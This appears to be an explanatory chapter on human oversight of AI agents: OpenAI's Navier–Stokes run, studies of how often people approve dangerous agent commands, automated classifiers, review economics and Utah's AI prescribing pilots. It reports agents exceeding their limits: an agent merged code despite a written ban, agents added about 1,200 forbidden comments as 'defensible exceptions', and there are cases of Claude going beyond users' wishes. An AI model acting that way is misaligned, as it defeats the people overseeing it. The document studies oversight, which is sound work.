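Some claims are about a single achievement, so there is no rate to check, but most of the seven questions still apply. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Its agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

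OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), documents a good deal of human direction, though a reader could infer from those two numbers that the machine ran by itself.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems before the run. They had heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones and a few others. They split the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. The staff also set easier problems, including a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

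OpenAI's staff changed course at least once during the run. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They gave these agents the Euler solution and switched them to a more fully trained version of the model when one became available. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

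After the run, another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that after the computer's check, people only need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean means the same as the original problem.

How autonomous the work on Navier–Stokes was depends on what is counted, as it did for the laboratories' figures on their own code. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages with almost no human involvement, but counted by problems solved, the work was less autonomous, because people chose the problem, divided it up and redirected the work partway through. The documented interventions were few, but each affected thousands of agents. OpenAI reports how many messages and tokens the agents used but not how many people worked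 on the effort or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate the human hours.

The mathematics still appears to be the agents' work, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied a step of the proof. Quanta's phrase, autonomous agents "under their direction", seems about right. It is unclear whether the agents needed that direction. OpenAI could find out by giving the same model only the official problem statement and not intervening, but company representatives said a similar effort for a customer would cost $15 million. The agents' success rate is also unclear. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced one solution, but it moved agents away from the other problems, so the lack of other solutions isn't evidence that the agents would have failed to solve them.

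The dispute over credit concerns a different human contribution, the ideas available before the run began. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems with the help of several companies' models. By 15 August they had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout. He says almost nobody else was pursuing this approach, so hearing that OpenAI had also used an outside force was "a bright red flag". He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and says he got no answer, but he also says, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

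OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour which prompted its effort was about this work, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on the forced Euler problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involves no outside force. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". But OpenAI also said in its announcement that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

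The use of forcing is weaker evidence of copying than Buckmaster suggests. The official problem includes versions with a smooth outside force, and OpenAI gave every version to some group of agents, so some of them would have tried forcing anyway. That doesn't explain how they found a method that worked. One undisputed source is the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing the strategy. Quanta reports that both teams relied heavily on it. OpenAI's agents could also search a stored copy of the internet.

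*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) finds no evidence proving that the model was trained on the private drafts. Outsiders would not be expected to have such evidence, since OpenAI holds the training data. The company says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. Those would help establish what its staff told the agents, but not what the model had already learned. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, and the investigators would need access to the training records as well as the prompts.

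## Whether people who approve each action catch the mistakes

Some companies claim the opposite, that a person approves everything their agent does. Even when this is true, the approval may offer little protection, because people can approve an action without reading it, or read it without seeing what is wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often that happens by giving people requests they should have refused.

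### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered Claude Code's permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

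143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
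| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Those commands were probably harder for people to catch too, so having a person approve whatever the classifier allows may add very little.

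Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of it may instead come from testers who approve everything quickly, since they could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the approvals. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, probably played a part, and some testers may not have understood what the command would do.

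### What the automated check does

In auto mode, actions that only read files and edits inside the project go ahead without the classifier. For other actions, the classifier checks what the action would do and whether the user's request covers it. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second one rechecks whatever the first would block. After a block, the agent usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

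Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, reports how the classifier performed on real work. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users can tell better than any classifier whether they agreed to something, and they do catch some mistakes in their own work: some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee had refused the action.

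The same account concludes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but on 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

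### How far the experiment carries over

The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt and a better idea of which commands look out of place. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real developers could well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode.

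Anthropic also sells the product, and customers get more out of it when it interrupts them less. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

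Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

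These percentages don't show which mode is safer, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 300 manual sessions and one in 100 auto mode sessions. The share of all sessions with serious harm would then be about 0.021% for manual approval and 0.024% for auto mode, so auto mode would have the higher rate, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. Anthropic could settle which rate is higher by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode. But users also chose their mode, and those who keep approving actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

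### When bad requests are common

People did much better in two smaller experiments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that can look harmless until someone compares them with earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoice rows.

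Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They worked in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
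| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible range for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes no benefit. Better prompts also take longer to read. Fifty of the shortest prompts would take about 14 minutes to read, and fifty of the best ones about 28, so a company that wants people to read this carefully has to show them fewer prompts.

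Commercial products mostly give the approver very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and that the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. For instance, a prompt to run a script may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

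In the second experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared people who approved each action with an automated reviewer and with people who wrote rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 54% for the automated reviewer. This result differs greatly from the one in Anthropic's experiment.

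| Study | Bad requests | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session that could run past 50 prompts | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, each action approved | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The studies used different people, tasks and kinds of bad request, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the frequency of bad requests probably explains much of the difference. Someone who has just refused a request has a reason to read the next one, and has little time to get tired over 12 or 18 decisions. Ordinary use is closer to Anthropic's experiment, because most prompts are harmless and there can be dozens in a session. The smaller studies are better evidence of what people can catch when alert.

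### Commands, plans and standing rules

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This doesn't prove they are careless, since someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved a refusal. The experiment is stronger evidence because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan comes before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and it covers many actions at once. Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts. A developer can tell whether a plan to fix the shipping charge describes the fix they wanted, while a permission prompt requires them to work out whether a technical command is safe. This contrast suggests asking for approval when there are few decisions to make and the person knows something the agent doesn't.

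The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure what share of mistakes they catch, because people also reject plans when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. Measuring that share would take an experiment with deliberately faulty plans.

Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all the checks. For these users, auto mode did not replace careful approval of each action.

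*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. The reports don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is. But they suggest that the two problems are connected, because people who get hundreds of prompts they can't evaluate tend to allow everything.

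Software can make this worse by treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people check an agent's actions depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. For example, someone who approves ten deletions in a test folder hasn't agreed to deletions in general. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. Otherwise the agent may propose a different command that does the same thing.

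In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who approved every action. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions to be made when prompts appeared. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The reason for the group's worse result is unclear because the arrangements differed in several ways.

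### Checking the work afterwards

A person can also let the agent work and check what it produced. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on shortcuts when they did this:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
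- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. That seems right for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and relying on tests can be reasonable if the tests are good. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material is much harder to defend, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A company would probably record this as a full human review.

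*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

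The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this is only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The same could happen when people approve plans, since an agent can follow a sensible series of steps and still get one wrong.

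For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and tested it against the ordinary record of the agent's actions. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could look things up online. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

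The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. This may be because the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met, whether or not the agent had met it. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out that the display helps people catch more errors. But a company that adopted the display because reviewers worked faster and felt more confident could easily conclude that review had improved when it hadn't.

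### Whether oversight wears people down

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, but they are still expected to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill.

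Agents make oversight harder because they produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make the next user's oversight worse.

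Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. Evidence that people lose skill over months or years comes mostly from other kinds of automation, from uses of AI such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Short-term fatigue and long-term skill loss also need different remedies, because a break can restore someone's attention but not their ability to read code they no longer write.

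Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because using a search engine means judging a result, while using an agent means authorising actions as they happen. They also doubt that better tools will be enough, because explanations only help people who have the attention to examine them. The green ticks in the browser study fit this concern.

Their remedies cover both the software and the organisation around it:

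| Problem | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewing related actions in one batch |
| Accepting the agent's view too readily | Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's |
| Loss of skill | Doing the work regularly without AI |
| Pressure to approve | Dropping volume targets, and giving approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it |
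| Not knowing whether review works | Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches |

Planting errors is probably the best first step, because the results would show whether the other remedies are needed. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test with one planted error per person. An employer could plant more, and ten would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who catches nine in ten from one who catches one in seven. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

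Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer and vice president at Amazon, agrees that people who approve agents' actions stop paying attention, but he proposes relying on them less. In remarks to The Register in June 2026, covered in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

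Amazon instead limits what its agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which further rules narrow for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record what it did and on whose behalf. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the step that caused it.

Brandwine argues from experience and offers no measurements. Fatigue doesn't weaken fixed limits, but somebody has to write them, and they may not cover a mistake nobody foresaw. Making a person responsible may encourage them to grant fewer permissions, but it won't stop an outage that is already under way. The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what agents may do without approval so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. They disagree mainly about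 how much a company can rely on human attention. The experiments support Brandwine on long runs of routine prompts. But people in Hossain and colleagues' study caught about three-quarters of the bad requests when they had a few important decisions to make and good information, so approval is worth keeping for decisions like those.

### Choosing what a person should check

Each way of involving a person suits a different kind of mistake. The examples in this table are mistakes the agent could have made in the shipping fix.

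| What the person does | A mistake it could catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approves actions | A command that would delete live orders | The prompt looks like dozens of harmless ones |
| Approves the plan | Changing the price of orders that customers have already paid for | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Watches and can interrupt | Rewriting the whole checkout page to fix one charge | Nobody is looking, or the action is over too quickly |
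| Reviews the result | Rounding some prices incorrectly | The reviewer skims, or the damage is already done |

Whether a person should approve each action depends first on whether a mistake can be undone. If the agent is editing code that won't reach customers until someone releases it, a prompt for each edit adds little, because a reviewer can still reject the result. But if the agent is deleting live orders, a later review would come too late, so something has to stop the command before it runs. This should preferably be a fixed limit or an automated check, with a person's approval for the few cases where deletion might be legitimate.

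Irreversible actions may be uncommon. In Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that made 500 calls would need it for about four of them, and the user could spend several minutes on each. The main weakness is that software would have to select those calls, and nobody would review an irreversible action that it missed.

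Watching an agent works best for mistakes that develop slowly, such as drifting into work that nobody requested. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched. Two of them said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient or unreliable. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Being able to interrupt is therefore a poor substitute for approval when an action takes a second and can't be reversed.

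For the shipping fix, the developer could approve a short plan listing which orders will change, then let the agent edit and test the code without asking for approval at each step. The agent would have no permission to alter live orders unless the developer approved that specific change. The second developer would still review the code against the original request before release, and would work out a few prices by hand instead of relying on the agent's summary.

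## Deciding which work can go without human review

Human review costs time on every item and still misses mistakes, so a company needs a way to decide which work should have it. Four questions settle most cases, in this order:

1. Can someone undo the result?
2. Can someone check it cheaply?
3. How large is the worst loss?
4. Who bears that loss?

Reversibility comes first because it can make the other questions easy to answer. If an agent garbles a help page and anyone can restore the old version in a minute, the worst loss is small, whoever bears it. The table applies the questions to four jobs that the online shop with the shipping fault might give an agent.

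| Job | Undo? | Cheap check? | Worst loss | Who bears it | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix spelling on help pages | Yes | Yes | A confusing page | Mostly the shop | No review |
| Refund shipping charges of up to $20 | Partly, since customers may not pay the money back | Yes, against payment records | $20, unless a fault repeats it thousands of times | The shop | No review, with a daily limit and sample audits |
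| Correct prices on unpaid orders | Yes, until the customer pays | Yes, by recalculating | Many overcharged customers | Customers first | Automatic recalculation and sample audits |
| Delete customer accounts | No | No, since the request may be fake | Permanent loss of records | Customers | A person approves each one |

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) also emphasises reversibility, asking how quickly people will notice a mistake, how cleanly they can undo it, and what would prove the work right. By this standard, an agent can have more autonomy when restructuring a payment system with strong tests and a clean rollback than when automating documentation that nobody can check against a reliable original. This is a good argument against judging work by how important it sounds. But restoring the old payment code doesn't return money that the new code wrongly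 took, so a company also has to ask whether it can undo the effects of a change.

The second question can also determine which work an agent gets in the first place. Hutchison runs a two-person software company and has an agent that builds code changes overnight. In *The Agent That Never Merges*, Hutchison (2026) says an issue belongs in the agent's queue if a cheap model could fix it that night without asking any questions. A person builds planned features that depend on a design document, working alongside an agent. A person also decides every merge, so the sorting mainly makes the morning's review easier.

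### When a review pays for itself

For work that falls between the obvious cases, a company can compare the cost of reviewing an item with the loss that the review prevents. Let p be the chance that an item contains a harmful error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of one review. Reviewing N items costs N·c. About N·p of them contain a harmful error, the reviewer catches N·p·d of those, and each catch saves L. Dividing both sides by N gives the break-even rule. Review pays when

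p·d·L > c

Suppose one item in a thousand contains a harmful error, each error costs $10,000, and a review costs $2. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves an average of $1.36 per item, which is less than the review costs. One who catches 89% saves $8.90 and is well worth paying. (These are the catch rates of the testers and the automated classifier in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.)

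The first result doesn't mean that the work is safe without review. Errors cost $10 per item on average, and the weak reviewer recovers only $1.36 of that. The company could find a better reviewer or reduce the errors. If an item is worth less than $10 to the company, it shouldn't have the agent do this work at all.

The cost of a review, c, is easy to get wrong. It should include the cost of rejecting good work. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good items, roughly as people did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and each rejection wastes $5 of someone's time, this adds about $0.50 per review, bringing c to about $2.50.

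The catch rate d should cover only errors that other checks would have missed. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six of the 1,053 commands after the classifier had allowed them. In the example above, adding a similar reviewer after a similar classifier would save about six cents per item, so it would not be worth $2.

### Where the rule fails

The rule uses average losses, so it is a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. An error that costs $1 billion once in 100 million items also averages $10 per item, so the rule treats it the same as the $10,000 error. A company worth $50 million can pay for the smaller errors out of revenue, but the large one would destroy it. If the possible loss has no clear limit, the company should make the action impossible or require approval, whatever the average.

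Errors that occur together cause a similar problem. The imaginary insurer handles 10,000 claims a day, so an error rate of 0.1% could mean ten errors every day. It could also mean no errors for 999 days and then, after a faulty update, 10,000 on one day. At $10,000 each, that day's errors would cost $100 million. The rule also undervalues review in the second case, because a reviewer who catches the first error can stop the agent before it makes the rest.

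If L includes only the company's own losses, the rule ignores harm to others. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses a patient a $10,000 treatment, and handling the complaint costs the insurer $100. With L at $100, even the better reviewer saves only nine cents, so the insurer would stop reviewing refusals. L should also include the patient's loss, though a regulator or a court may have to require insurers to include it.

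Nobody knows the error rate of a new system. Test results help, but the test tasks may be easier than the real ones. A company that wants to know the error rate needs people to check real work.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose people check n randomly chosen items and find no defects. If the true defect rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A clean sample therefore puts the defect rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 clean items put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%.

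A small sample of tasks is weak evidence of an agent's defect rate. Osmani recommends reviewing the last ten agent tasks and asking whether each had the right level of autonomy. This is a sensible way to notice a mismatch, but even ten flawless tasks would be compatible with a defect rate as high as 26%.

The rule of three assumes that the auditor spots every defect. If the auditor catches only half of them, the upper bound on the defect rate rises from 3/n to 6/n, so finding no defects in 300 items would show only that the rate is under 2%. If the auditor catches 13.6%, the same result would show only that the rate is under about 7%. A company can estimate its auditors' catch rate by planting errors, as described in the previous section.

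Together, the two rules show how much evidence a company needs before it stops reviewing. After n clean reviews, p·d is below about 3/n, and review pays only if p·d is above c/L. The company therefore needs about 3L/c clean items to conclude that review isn't worth its cost. This assumes that routine reviewers would catch errors at the same rate as the auditors. For a $20 refund and a $2 review, the company needs 30 clean items. For a $10,000 loss and the same $2 review, it needs 15,000, which would cost $30,000 to review, as much as three of the errors.

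The sample also has to be random and recent, and each kind of item needs a separate sample, because 300 error-free refunds don't show whether the agent handles price changes correctly.

### A hundred defects before the first warning

Audits continue after full review ends, but their purpose changes from establishing the defect rate to detecting when it rises. This can be slow. If people audit 1% of items and 0.1% of items are defective, the agent completes 100,000 items on average before an audit finds the first defect, and by then about 100 defective items have gone out.

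Auditing 1% of items finds about one defect in 100, whatever the defect rate. A worse agent produces defects faster, so auditors find the first one sooner, but about 100 defects have still occurred by then. If each defect costs $10,000, losses before an audit first finds a problem are about $1 million when 1% of items are audited and about $100,000 when 10% are. Both figures double if the auditor misses half of the defects.

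Many companies will first hear about an agent's mistakes from customers, but that depends on the mistake. Customers will complain if they don't get a refund, but may keep quiet if they get it twice. Audits are most useful for mistakes that nobody outside the company has a reason to report, so a company should audit a larger share of the work where those mistakes can happen.

### Widening in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

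A company that doesn't know its error rate can start with a narrow group of items, review all of them, and reduce review as evidence accumulates. Meta's system for merging code, covered in the next section, starts by default with only the 5% of changes it scores as least risky, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

Utah has applied the same idea to medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

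ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
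| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) differs from the table on two details, mentioning one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. The state's own page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, matches the table on both.

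In the third stage, most prescriptions are issued without a physician's review, though a pharmacist presumably still fills each one. If the pharmacy counts as part of the system, a person still handles every prescription.

To advance, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These requirements would catch a very bad system, but 100 patients are too few to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. If the state judged agreement on 100 prescriptions, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about one time in five, and an AI with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fail about as often.

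A second pilot, in which an AI from Legion Health renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter requirements. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The last column of the table below gives the highest true disagreement rate compatible with just passing, at 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Disagreements allowed | True rate could be as high as |
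|---|---|---|
| Nolla, 95% of 100 | 5 | About 10% |
| Legion, over 98% of 250 | 4 | About 3.6% |
| Legion, over 99% of 1,000 | 9 | About 1.6% |

Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events does not rule out a low rate of serious harm. By the rule of three, if none occur in 100 patients, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one patient in 10,000 is seriously harmed would take about 30,000 patients with no such events. Some harms also take longer to appear than the twelve weeks that the first two stages must last.

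Similar limits apply to the software's hard stops, the conditions under which it must not prescribe. The state requires the AI to catch every such case, but this can be tested only with patients who should be stopped. If five such patients apply and the AI stops all five, its miss rate for these patients could still be as high as 45%.

The third stage adds evidence slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would sample 100. The one-year pilot would have at most nine months left, so they would review about 900. Finding no defects in that sample would put the defect rate below 0.33%.

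The pilot's safety therefore depends mostly on which drugs the AI may prescribe, and much less on how many patients each stage includes. The greater the possible harm and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the state is to test a use of AI. These criteria match the first and third questions above, and acne creams are a reasonable choice by them. The same three stages would be a poor basis for letting an AI prescribe a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

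### When the reviewers disagree

An older Utah pilot shows that whether an AI meets a benchmark can depend on who checks its work. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of all recommended renewals. The AI would have missed a 95% benchmark on the first figure and met it on the second.

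The 97% figure is the weaker evidence of the two. The second physician saw only the cases where the AI and the first physician disagreed, so the second check could raise the AI's score but never lower it. It would have missed any renewal that both had wrongly approved. A fairer test would also send the second physician a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) ended advance review after 250 patients, regardless of how their prescriptions were spread across the 191 permitted drugs. That could have meant little more than one case per drug. The state has since improved the rule by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before advance review ends for that group.

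Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answer is fair only if the physicians were reading carefully. They didn't accept 9% of renewals at first, which suggests that they weren't approving everything automatically.

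Utah also tries to settle who pays for the AI's mistakes. Each prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, and companies must insure against those mistakes or cover the cost themselves. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor normally does, because courts haven't yet had to decide.

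### Written rules and enforced permissions

Each stage assumes that the agent stays within its limits, and a written instruction is a weak way to ensure that. Duncan Grazier builds software called Whelk with a team of agents and no other people. The agents had written instructions never to merge a change, but on 24 September 2026 one of them did. Four days later Grazier turned the rule into a permission on the server, which now refuses any agent's request to merge. According to *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026), no agent merged anything between then and mid-November.

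Another rule, against writing comments in the code, remained only a written instruction in the file. Seven weeks after Grazier introduced it, the agents had added about 1,200 comments. Grazier describes each as "a small, defensible exception". In Grazier's experience, agents follow a written rule until they find a good reason to break it in a particular case, and they can usually find one.

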